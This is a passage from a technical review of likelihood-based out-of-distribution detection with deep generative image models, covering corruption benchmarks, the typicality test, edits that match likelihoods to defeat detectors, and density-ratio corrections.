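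Their Glow was trained to maximise likelihood, with a penalty on large gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. The penalty could have changed how the model responds to corruption, but a comparison with the flow-matching model that Bomatter and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2026 suggests that it made little difference. Flow matching trains a network to move noise to images along a continuous path, and the resulting model, unlike Glow, has no coupling layers.

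| Corruption | Glow, CIFAR-10 | Flow matching, CIFAR-10 | Glow, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Shot noise | 100.0 | 100 | 89.9 |
| Impulse noise | 99.9 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Speckle noise | 99.9 | 100 | – |
| Frosted-glass blur | 84.5 | 84 | 21.5 |
| Frost | 80.8 | 81 | 43.3 |
| Spatter | 80.3 | 77 | – |
| Snow | 70.4 | 69 | 43.8 |
| Brightness | 66.8 | 68 | 44.4 |
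| Pixelation | 63.4 | 61 | 31.4 |
| Saturation | 57.1 | 57 | – |
| JPEG compression | 42.4 | 45 | 14.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 37.7 | 40 | 21.0 |
| Fog | 30.5 | 33 | 10.1 |
| Defocus blur | 24.8 | 26 | 10.1 |
| Motion blur | 24.5 | 26 | 15.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 19.0 | 20 | – |
| Zoom blur | 18.4 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Contrast | 17.2 | 19 | 2.0 |

*AUROC of the log-likelihood. The Glow figures, from Viviers and colleagues, are averages over five severities; Bomatter and colleagues pooled the severities.*

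The corruptions fall in the same order in both CIFAR-10 columns, apart from ties, and the values never differ by more than about three points. Glow and the flow-matching model have different architectures and training objectives, so this pattern probably comes more from the images and from likelihood itself than from the details of either network.

How well the models detect a corruption depends mostly on how it changes the predictability of neighbouring pixels. The four kinds of noise make neighbours unpredictable, and both models detect them almost perfectly. Low contrast and ordinary blur make neighbours more alike, and both models rate the damaged images as less suspicious than clean ones. Frosted-glass blur, unlike ordinary blur, makes small images rougher because it shuffles pixels, and its AUROC is 84.

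Removing information from an image can either raise or lower its likelihood. Pixelation slightly lowers the likelihood on CIFAR-10, presumably because it leaves sharp edges between blocks. JPEG compression also creates block edges, but it discards enough fine detail to raise the likelihood slightly overall.

### What the average hides

Viviers and colleagues report a headline AUROC for Glow's log-likelihood of 57.7 on CIFAR-10 and 36.2 on ImageNet200, though their detailed results for the 19 CIFAR-10 corruptions average 58.8. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly better than guessing, but performance varies widely by corruption. Glow is close to perfect on noise and almost perfectly wrong on strong blur and low contrast.

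The AUROC is below 50 for eight of the 19 corruptions on CIFAR-10. Reversing the rankings for those eight would raise the average AUROC from 58.8 to 78.3, but this would require knowing the type of corruption in advance.

A single corruption can have opposite effects at different severities. Glow's AUROC for the saturation corruption at severities 1 to 5 is 23.9, 12.1, 69.4, 88.0 and 92.2, and the average of 57.1 obscures this split. In the benchmark's recipe, the first two severities reduce colour saturation and the other three increase it. Lower saturation makes the red, green and blue values nearly equal and thus easy to predict from one another.

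The average also depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes. The smaller number of noise corruptions in ImageNet200 explains very little of the drop from CIFAR-10, although Viviers and colleagues attribute the drop to it. Noise makes up nearly the same share of both benchmarks, with three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet200 and four of the 19 in CIFAR-10. On the 15 corruptions that both benchmarks contain, Glow's CIFAR-10 average is 57.4, still 21 points above its ImageNet200 average.

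The drop instead occurs within each corruption, as all 15 have a lower AUROC on ImageNet200. The AUROC for frosted-glass blur falls from 84.5 to 21.5, so its smoothing seems to outweigh its shuffling on ImageNet200. For Gaussian noise at severity 1, it falls from 100 to 65.6. Differences in corruption strength or resizing, or the greater variety of the training photographs, could explain part of the drop, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

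Restricting the likelihood to fine detail does not help. Viviers and colleagues also trained a flow that models only an image's fine detail, given a smoothed copy of the image. Its log-likelihood averaged 58.3 on CIFAR-10, with 100 for Gaussian noise and 10.4 for contrast. On ImageNet200, the average was only 25.5.

### Reconstruction errors as a comparison

Two of the baselines in the same experiments use reconstruction errors instead of a pure likelihood, on the assumption that a model reproduces familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The VAE's score combines the structural similarity between the image and its reconstruction with the latent code's divergence from its usual distribution. The diffusion model's score is computed by adding noise to the image, removing it with the model, and comparing the result with the original, both pixel by pixel and through the features of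 a trained network.

| Corruption and score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, Glow likelihood | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, VAE | 64.2 | 79.0 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise, diffusion | 75.6 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Gaussian blur, Glow likelihood | 44.3 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian blur, VAE | 43.0 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
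| Gaussian blur, diffusion | 48.7 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 82.2 | 95.1 |
| Contrast, Glow likelihood | 39.2 | 20.9 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Contrast, VAE | 23.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Contrast, diffusion | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 45.0 |

*AUROC on CIFAR-10, from Viviers and colleagues.*

Glow is the most sensitive to noise, but its AUROC for blur and contrast gets worse as the corruption gets more severe. The VAE has the same weakness, even though its score is not a likelihood. The VAE's compressed latent code keeps mostly coarse structure, so the model reproduces smooth images more easily than detailed ones.

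The diffusion model detects strong blur as well as noise. When it removes the added noise, it restores the texture of an ordinary photograph, which differs from the texture of a noisy image and is missing from a blurred one. Its detection of contrast changes is close to chance, because the small amount of added noise leaves the overall light and dark areas almost unchanged, so the model does not correct them.

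The amount of added noise controls this trade-off. The results above come from starting the reconstruction at step 20 of a 1,000-step process. A version that started at step 150 and compared only network features raised the average for Gaussian blur from 71.0 to 78.5 but lowered it for Gaussian noise from 92.8 to 64.6. Across all corruptions, the step-20 version averaged 67.5 on CIFAR-10 and 62.9 on ImageNet200, better than Glow on both. The VAE averaged 48.9 and 39.3.

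### Noise too faint to see

Corruptions much weaker than severity 1 in CIFAR-10-C can still lower likelihoods. In *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Li and Kluger (2022) changed pixel values by a single brightness level, randomly up or down. In one test, each value had a 50 percent chance of changing, and in the other every value changed. People can hardly tell the altered images from the originals, but the likelihoods dropped sharply for every kind of model tested.

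| Model | Type | Original | Half of the values changed | All values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | Autoregressive | 2.80 | 3.82 | 3.98 |
| PixelCNN++ | Autoregressive | 2.92 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| DenseFlow | Normalizing flow | 2.98 | 3.80 | 4.02 |
| Flow++ | Normalizing flow | 3.09 | 3.86 | 4.08 |
| VDVAE | VAE | 2.84 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| VDM | Diffusion | 2.49 | 3.75 | 3.97 |

*Bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, from Li and Kluger; a lower figure means a higher likelihood.*

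Changing half of an image's pixel values by one level is barely visible to people, but it lowers the log-likelihood under the Sparse Transformer by 1.02 bits per dimension. Replacing CIFAR-10 images with SVHN's photographs of house numbers raises the log-likelihood under Glow by only slightly more, 1.075 bits per dimension.

The reason noise lowers the likelihood is clearest in an autoregressive model. In a patch of plain sky, the model might give one value of the next pixel a probability of 90 percent and each of the two adjacent values 4 percent. Noise that shifts the pixel from the likeliest value by one level then lowers the log-likelihood by log₂(0.90/0.04), or about 4.5 bits. Noise also disturbs the earlier pixels that the model uses to make the prediction.

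Some of the drop in likelihood is unavoidable, because no model can predict random changes, and the entropy identity limits how much. Moving every value up or down by one level with equal chance adds at most one bit of entropy per dimension. The Sparse Transformer's log-likelihood falls by 1.18 bits per dimension, so by this reference's calculation at least 0.18 bits come from a poorer fit to the noisy images. On 64 × 64 CelebA faces, the negative log-likelihood of an autoregressive network that Li and Kluger trained in the usual way rose from 2.25 to 4.35 bits per dimension, and at least 1.10 bits of that 2.10-bit increase come from a poorer fit.

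The noise also removes most of the differences between models. The Sparse Transformer's lead over PixelCNN++ shrinks from 0.12 bits per dimension on the original images to 0.02 when half of the values change. Li and Kluger conclude that much of the improvement in likelihoods came from better modelling of the least significant bit of each value, which has little to do with what an image shows.

Training on noisy images helps somewhat. Li and Kluger trained the same network on images at many noise levels and told it the level each time. Tested at the setting for clean images, the most robust version lost 0.42 bits when half the values changed, compared with 0.92 for ordinary training, but it did worse on unaltered images, at 3.20 bits per dimension instead of 2.91. A version with a different noise schedule did slightly better on unaltered images, at 2.87, but still lost 0.88 bits when half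 the values changed.

Kim trained Glow on CIFAR-10 or CelebA and measured how much noise it takes to remove SVHN's advantage, adding Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise's standard deviation σ and came close to 100 once σ exceeded about 0.01, which is about 2.6 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Kim also derives a lower bound on the gap between familiar images and noisy unfamiliar ones:

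E_p*[log p(x)] − E_q′[log p(x)] ≥ (d/2) ln(e^(2H(q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(p*) − KL(p*‖p)

Here q′ is the distribution of the unfamiliar images with the noise added, H(q) is their entropy without it, and d is the number of pixel values. The first term on the right is a lower limit on the entropy of the noisy images. This term grows with σ, so enough noise always makes the bound positive.

The following calculation is this reference's own and applies the bound to a specific model. The sum H(p*) + KL(p*‖p) is the model's average negative log-likelihood on familiar images, which can be measured. For the Glow model of Nalisnick's group, it was 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. Gaussian noise alone has an entropy of log₂(4.13σ) bits per dimension, with σ in brightness levels, and this exceeds 3.464 when σ is above about 2.7. Above that threshold, noisy images must have a lower average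 likelihood than the CIFAR-10 test images, whatever they looked like before the noise was added. The threshold is very close to the σ at which Kim's AUROC approached 100.

The same reasoning explains the perfect scores on noisy CIFAR-10 images. At severity 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 levels and an entropy of 5.4 bits per dimension. If we ignore clipping, the average log-likelihood of these images must therefore be at least 1.9 bits per dimension below that of clean ones. Blur and low contrast reduce entropy, so no comparable guarantee exists for them.

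### Difficulty is not the same as low likelihood

One might expect the corruptions that change an image most to have the lowest likelihoods. The 2025 ranking in *HYBOOD* by Lee and colleagues shows why that does not follow. HYBOOD combines a Glow-based flow with a simple classifier that uses the flow's latent codes. Its corruption difficulty ranking does not use the likelihood. For each corruption, it adds up the ranks from three other measures:

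- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the corruption moves the latent codes from those of the training images;
- the mutual information between the codes of the training and test images, where a lower value counts as more difficult;
- the minimum description length, a measure of image complexity.

| CIFAR-10-C corruption | Distance rank | Information rank | Complexity rank | Sum | Glow AUROC |
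|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 99.9 |
| Speckle noise | 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 99.9 |
| Contrast | 5 | 2 | 13 | 20 | 17.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 | 100.0 |
| Motion blur | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 | 24.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 19 | 15 | 6 | 40 | 37.7 |
| JPEG compression | 17 | 19 | 5 | 41 | 42.4 |
| Snow | 11 | 12 | 18 | 41 | 70.4 |

*The five most difficult and three least difficult of 19 corruptions according to Lee and colleagues; a lower sum means more difficult. The last column repeats the likelihood results of Viviers and colleagues.*

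Contrast and Gaussian noise tie for third place, although they move the likelihood in opposite directions. Both shift the latent codes a long way, but the size of the shift does not show whether the density is higher or lower at the new position. The ranking matches classification performance better than it matches likelihood, since HYBOOD's classifier tends to do worst on the corruptions near the top.

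On MNIST-C, fog moves log-densities farthest from those of clean digits, followed by impulse noise and stripes. Digits with any of these three corruptions lie farther from clean digits in log-density than FashionMNIST clothes do, so a detector that thresholds this distance would flag foggy digits more readily than clothes.

The sum of ranks is a rough measure, and the unaltered digits in MNIST-C provide a check on it. They should rank last in difficulty, and they do by distance and by mutual information, but they rank eleventh of 16 by complexity. As a result, rescaled digits rank as less difficult than unaltered ones. The complexity measure describes how an image looks, whether or not it is corrupted, so adding it to the other two mixes the effect of a corruption with the original appearance of the images.

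## How matched likelihoods defeat the detectors

Editing unfamiliar images can often shift their likelihoods into the range of familiar images. The typicality test, which flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, detects unedited SVHN images but fails when unfamiliar and familiar images have the same average likelihood.

### The typicality test on unedited images

The test comes from information theory. For a distribution p with entropy H, a batch of m images belongs to the typical set if

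H − ε ≤ −(1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ) ≤ H + ε

for some small ε. When m is large, almost every batch drawn from p satisfies this condition, so a large distance ε̂ from the normal average counts as a warning. To set the 99-percent bootstrap threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues drew 50 batches from 5,000 ID test images. They then cut another 5,000 test images into batches to count false alarms, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different splits.

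Larger batches help because their averages vary less. If the log-likelihoods of single ID images have a standard deviation s, the averages of batches of m images have a standard deviation of s/√m, and the threshold is about 2.6s/√m. If a source's average log-likelihood differs from the ID average by s, batches of 7 images exceed the threshold about half the time. If the difference is only 0.1s, the same detection rate requires batches of about 660 images.

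| Model and training set | Batches from | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8 | 69 | 100 |
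| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 99 | 100 | 100 |

*Percentage of batches flagged by the typicality test, from Nalisnick and colleagues.*

With batches of ten images, the test solves the original problem, flagging every batch of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model and every batch of CIFAR-10 photographs under the SVHN model. But under PixelCNN it flags letters no more often than clothes, because the likelihood histograms of the two overlap almost perfectly. The same letters are easy to detect with a VAE, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the images.

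With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flags only about 20 percent of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each batch contains 150 images. A simple explanation is that the two datasets have nearly the same average log-likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attribute the failure to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. But the two datasets have different classes, and a subset in that direction would not explain the failure anyway, since they had shown that the test is reliable for large batches unless the typical set of the OOD source lies inside the model's.

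A Glow model trained on CelebA fails more severely. Its average log-likelihood on the CelebA training images is closer to its average on the CIFAR images than to its average on the CelebA test images. Any threshold on distance from the training average that is low enough to flag the CIFAR images would therefore flag the CelebA test images too.

The group also tried other statistical tests. A t-test, which compares two averages, did about as well as the typicality test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole histograms, so it can also detect differences in spread or shape. It flagged 89 percent of CIFAR-10 batches under the ImageNet model at m = 25, against the typicality test's 74 percent, but it never flagged a batch of two. Neither the t-test nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could detect the letters under PixelCNN. A test that used the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the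 pixels flagged every batch of ten letters, but only 27 percent of the batches of ten MNIST digits, which the typicality test always flagged.

### The same test after a change of contrast

Yufeng Zhang and colleagues ran the typicality test on the contrast-matched images described earlier. Their CIFAR-10 model was a Glow checkpoint released by Nalisnick's group, so poor retraining does not explain the results.

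| Glow trained on | OOD images | Unedited, m = 10 | Contrast factor k | Edited, m = 2 | Edited, m = 5 | Edited, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.9 | 2.0 | 39.2 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 100 | 0.3 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 100 | 0.02 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.12 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 100 | 0.08 | 44.1 | 50.7 | 55.2 |
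| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 87.1 | 0.005 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 99.7 | 10.0 | 74.0 | 88.2 | 95.8 |

*AUROC of the typicality test, from Yufeng Zhang and colleagues.*

Doubling the contrast of SVHN lowers the AUROC from 99.9 to 27.2 in batches of ten, and reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 to 0.12 lowers it from 100 to 25.0. In most rows, the test rates the edited OOD batches as more normal than genuine ID batches. MNIST is an exception because its AUROC stays high and rises with the batch size, so even a tenfold increase in contrast did not fully align its average likelihood with that of the clothing images.

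The attack also works on VAEs, where the test uses a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead of the exact value. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, reducing the contrast of MNIST to 0.4 lowered the AUROC from 100 to 39.1 in batches of ten. With a VAE trained on SVHN, reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 to 0.4 lowered it from 100 to 49.8. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, raising the contrast of SVHN to 1.5 lowered it from 99.8 to 60.0 in batches of 25 and from 100 to 53.6 in batches of 50. The VAE was better than Glow at telling unedited CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 73.8 in batches of 50 and 88.4 in batches of 150.

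Average likelihoods can also match when no image has been edited. The CIFAR-10 Glow gives SVHN likelihoods that are too high and CelebA likelihoods that are too low, and the test detects each dataset separately almost perfectly in batches of five. When Yufeng Zhang and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts, the high and low scores partly cancelled out, and the AUROC fell to 60.8 in batches of five and 52.8 in batches of ten. Mixed batches also violate group detection's assumption that all images in a batch come from one source.

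### What a single number allows

These failures follow from a general limit. Let a = log p(x), and let p(a) and q(a) be the normalised histograms of a for ID and OOD images. A rule that uses only a must flag an image whenever a falls in some set A of values. Its false-alarm rate is then the share of ID images with a in A, and its detection rate is the share of OOD images with a in A. The difference between the two rates is largest when A contains exactly the values where q(a) exceeds p(a). Therefore

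detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ T, where T = ½ ∫ |q(a) − p(a)| da

T is half the area between the two histograms. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. The limit holds for one-sided thresholds, two-sided thresholds and any neural network that takes a as its only input. Rules that decide partly at random cannot beat it either, because they only average over several choices of A.

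The inequality also limits the AUROC. At a false-alarm rate f, the detection rate is at most f + T and cannot exceed 1. The area under this boundary gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + T − T²/2

If the histograms differ by T = 0.1, for example, no rule based on the log-likelihood alone can have an AUROC above 59.5. If they coincide, every such rule has an AUROC of 50, no matter how different the images look or how good the model is.

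If the histograms are identical, batches do not help, because m independent values of a have the same joint distribution for both sources. If the averages agree but the shapes differ, a test of the whole histogram, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, can still become more accurate as m grows. The typicality test cannot use the difference in shape because it reduces the batch to its average.

### Scores below 50, and why larger batches may not help

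A perfect match would give an AUROC of 50, so values such as 27.2 and 9.3 mean the match is imperfect. An example constructed for this reference shows how such values can arise. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID and OOD images follow normal distributions centered on the training average, but the OOD values have only 0.3 times the spread. The typicality test scores an image by how far its log-likelihood is from that average. Most OOD images are closer to the average than most ID images, so they look less suspicious.

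Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard Gaussian numbers. An ID image is at distance s|Z₁| from the average and an OOD image at distance 0.3s|Z₂|. The AUROC is the probability that the OOD image is farther away:

P(0.3|Z₂| > |Z₁|) = P(|Z₁/Z₂| < 0.3) = (2/π) arctan 0.3 ≈ 0.19

The last step holds because the ratio of two independent standard Gaussian variables follows a Cauchy distribution. The AUROC is therefore about 19. A threshold that flags one percent of ID images would almost never flag an OOD image, because the threshold lies more than eight OOD standard deviations from the average.

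Averaging over m images divides both spreads by √m, so their ratio stays at 0.3 and the AUROC stays at 19 for every batch size. Two rows of the table show this pattern. Random pixels at contrast 0.02 score between 9 and 12 at all three batch sizes, which corresponds to a spread ratio of about 0.16. Such a small ratio is plausible because images of random pixels are statistically almost alike. NotMNIST at contrast 0.005 stays between 23 and 25, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.4.

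Equal averages cannot explain why the AUROC for SVHN at contrast 2.0 falls from 39.2 at m = 2 to 27.2 at m = 10. It would fall this way if CIFAR-10 test images deviated slightly from the training average and the edited SVHN images did not. As m grows, averaging reduces the random variation but not the deviation, so the ID batches look increasingly anomalous. In the same normal model, a spread ratio of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.36 ID standard deviations give AUROCs of 39, 34 and 27 for m = 2, 5 and 10, close to the measured 39.2, 33.5 and 27.2. CIFAR-10 test images score slightly lower than training images under Glow, but the good fit does not prove that this gap is the cause.

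With a Glow trained on CelebA, the typicality test's AUROC for unedited CIFAR-10 images falls from 21.4 at m = 2 to 7.2 at m = 5 and 1.7 at m = 10. Yufeng Zhang and colleagues warn that their CelebA comparison may be unfair to the test, because they could not get Glow's likelihoods for the CelebA training and test images to agree, even after 2,000 passes through the data. They add that the test should not score much below 50 when these likelihoods agree. The example with a spread ratio of 0.3 contradicts this, because the test scores 19 there with no difference between training and test images.

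### Moving latent codes to the typical radius

A detector could also ignore log p(x) and test for typicality in a flow's latent space. The latent codes of ID images should lie about √d from the centre of the Gaussian, so the detector would flag codes at any other distance. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with Glow and found it unreliable even on unedited images. Under the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged only 35 percent of SVHN batches at m = 25, and under the FashionMNIST model it never flagged MNIST.

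Yufeng Zhang and colleagues showed that an editor can defeat this detector completely. They used a Glow trained on FashionMNIST whose final latent code has 768 entries, and edited each OOD image in three steps:

1. Encode the image x as its latent code z.
2. Rescale the code to z′ = √768 · z/‖z‖, which changes its length but not its direction.
3. Decode z′ into a new image.

The new images still showed clear digits or letters, but every rescaled code has the same log-density, −(768/2) ln(2πe) ≈ −1,090 nats, the value expected of a typical code. A detector that uses only the distance from the centre would rate these digits as more normal than nearly all real pictures of clothes.

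The typical shell therefore contains codes of both digits and clothes, and the direction of a code is more informative about the image than its length. This also helps explain why Glow does not generate digits. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random code points within 60 degrees of a given direction is below 10⁻⁴¹. If the codes of digits are concentrated around a few directions, random sampling will almost never produce them, even though they lie in the typical shell.

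The rescaling controls only the latent term. The edited image's volume term can still be unusual, so its log p(x) may not match. Unlike contrast matching, the edit also requires running the flow in both directions. Yufeng Zhang and colleagues report that their detector, which estimates a KL divergence from the latent codes, withstands both edits in most cases.

### Typical sets or estimation error

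The typicality test works on unedited SVHN images, but this does not show why they score so high. According to the typical-set hypothesis, house numbers lie in regions where the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images has a high density but almost no probability, like the grey picture at the centre of the Gaussian. Alternatively, the true density there may be zero and the model's estimate wrong. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue for estimation error.

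No detector can beat chance against every possible OOD source, because a detector reduces each image to a single score. Moving probability between images with the same score creates a different source with the same histogram of scores. In a round two-dimensional Gaussian, for example, the log-density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving every point along its circle to a diagonal line turns the cloud into a line without changing any point's log-density under that Gaussian.

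This extends the histogram argument to perfect models and to scores not based on likelihood. It does not show that the sources a detector misses will occur in practice. For the log-likelihood, contrast matching, an ordinary image edit, produces an approximate example of such a source.

Lily Zhang and colleagues also state that whenever the log-likelihood is no better than chance, the typicality score isn't either. This is true if the ID and OOD histograms coincide, but not in general. For unedited SVHN, a one-sided likelihood threshold does far worse than chance, while the typicality test has an AUROC of 91.2 with batches of only two images.

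They raise three objections to the typical-set hypothesis:

- **Overlap.** If house numbers had a positive density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the two sources would overlap and no detector could separate them perfectly. It is more plausible that even an infinite sample of CIFAR-10 images would never contain a house number.
- **Bad models can win.** With overlapping sources, a wrong model can detect better than the true distribution. The group treated a trained Glow as the truth and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model was worse on samples from the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected CelebA better, with an AUROC of 98 against 96.
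- **Arbitrariness.** If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, a sequence of 100 heads is the single most probable result of 100 flips, but it lies outside the typical set. Swapping it for one of the sequences with 75 heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. Small size and high probability therefore do not single out the typical set.

The first two objections are weaker than they look. Two Gaussians overlap everywhere, but a detector makes practically no mistakes if they are far apart. It is also unsurprising that a wrong model may do better against one particular source, because the true ID density contains no information about that source. The coin example, however, shows that typicality needs further justification. A hundred heads look suspicious mainly because a stuck coin would produce them, and this reasoning assumes that a stuck coin is one of the alternatives.

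If estimation error is the explanation, a good model must somehow be very wrong about images of house numbers. Lily Zhang and colleagues show how this could happen with an example of a million ID images, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD images with a true probability of zero. Suppose a model gives one percent of the total probability to the OOD images, spread evenly. Each OOD image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each ID image. But the average negative log-likelihood of the ID images rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.82, and 99 percent of the model's samples are still ID images. With only 100 OOD images, a hundredth as much misplaced probability would have the same effect on each image's likelihood and be even harder to notice.

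This may resemble the situation with real images, since there are far fewer smooth pictures than textured ones. On this account, the typicality test works because it corrects the model's known bias towards scoring simple images too high, so an unusually high score suggests that an image is OOD. Lily Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give low likelihoods to chosen OOD images without reducing its likelihoods for ID images. Models without the error therefore exist, but ordinary training does not produce them.

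One of the two main replies is that Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, not of the true distribution, as Lily Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Because of estimation error, the model's density may well be high around images of house numbers even though that region holds little of the model's probability. This version of the hypothesis is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account.

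The other reply, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agrees that the sources probably do not overlap, but disputes that poor fit is to blame, because flows also give OOD images higher likelihoods than they give their own samples. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so the ranking can fail without any estimation error. This is a strong objection to the claim that a perfect density model would always rank images correctly. It does not show that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs has a high density at house numbers, because the samples come from the model's distribution.

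The same work explains the high density by the number of directions in which images vary. Suppose a model puts a tiny share δ of its probability on simple images. Both familiar and simple images have a spread σ in the directions in which they vary and a much smaller spread ε in the others, and the simple images vary in j fewer directions. With Gaussian densities, the peak at the simple images is higher than the peak at the familiar ones by a factor of about

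δ (σ/ε)ʲ

With j = 100, a ratio σ/ε of only 1.15 makes up for a δ of one in a million. The model would then almost never generate a simple image but would still give it the higher density.

Researchers have not agreed on why the detectors fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) still explains the failure with the typical-set hypothesis. Viviers and colleagues mention the criticism of that hypothesis but use a related gradient-norm score because it performs well on benchmarks. *Resultant* (2024) accepts the criticism and treats the fundamental cause as unresolved.

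### Changing the coordinates

Even a perfect density estimate would leave another problem, because density depends on how the images are represented. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the principle that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer after any continuous, invertible change of representation, since such a change loses no information. A perfect classifier would satisfy this principle, but density-based detectors do not, because a change of coordinates y = f(x) divides the density p_X(x) by |det(dy/dx)|.

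A linear contrast change applied to all images would be harmless, because it divides every density by the same number, k^D, and so preserves the ranking. Contrast matching works because it changes only the OOD images and leaves the model unchanged. A nonlinear change can alter the ranking even if it applies to every image. For example, storing the square root of each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the density by 2√x per pixel value, which is 0.4 for a dark value of 0.04 and 1.6 for a bright value of 0.64. By this reference's calculation, a bright image thus gains two bits per dimension over a dark one, nearly twice SVHN's lead over CIFAR-10.

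Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can choose the new densities almost at will. Let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep all coordinates of x except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

y_D = ∫ p_X(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, with t running from 0 to x_D

The determinant of this change of coordinates is p_X(x)/s(x), and dividing p_X(x) by it gives a new density of s(x). If s is high for anomalies and low for normal images, a one-sided threshold on a perfect density model will reject normal images and accept anomalies. Another choice of coordinates makes the density equal to 1 everywhere. Every batch then has ε̂ = 0, so the typicality test accepts every batch.

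Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that a flow's latent codes follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to decide which codes are anomalous.

These coordinates are artificial, but detectors that use a perfect model can also fail on ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh constructed a picture in which nearly all pixels are spread over a range of almost black shades. About one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but they all fall in a small range of colours, so their density is as high as that of the almost black ones. Both a one-sided threshold and the typicality test flag only the dark grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice.

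Lily Zhang and colleagues answer that no invertible change can raise a density of zero. If house numbers cannot occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would reject them in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real distributions are so cleanly separated, since adding any amount of Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. They also note that deep models in practice spread some density over the whole space, so the guarantee for zero density offers little help to detectors that use them.

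A ratio of two densities avoids the problem. If p is the density of familiar images and q is the density of a background set of other images, a change of coordinates divides both by the same determinant, which cancels in p(x)/q(x). The designer then has to choose q, which means deciding what kinds of anomaly the detector should find.

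## Scores that correct the likelihood

Dividing by a second density also removes the entropy that lets simple images score too well. Let q be the source of the images and r a reference density. Applying the entropy identity to the trained model p and to r gives

E_q[log r(x) − log p(x)] = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖r)

The entropy H(q) appears in both averages, so it cancels in their difference. The difference is high when the trained model fits the images worse than the reference does, so a high value should indicate OOD images. If a contrast change doesn't affect either divergence, it shifts log p and log r by the same log₂ k bits per dimension, so the difference stays the same.

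The choice of r still matters. If r fits the unfamiliar images badly, KL(q‖r) is large, which lowers the scores of the images that the detector should flag. Researchers have tried compression programs, models of corrupted images and models of general photographs as references.

### Subtracting the compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use a lossless image compressor as the reference. A compressor that stores an image in N bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2^−N. Their score is

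S(x) = b(x) − L(x)

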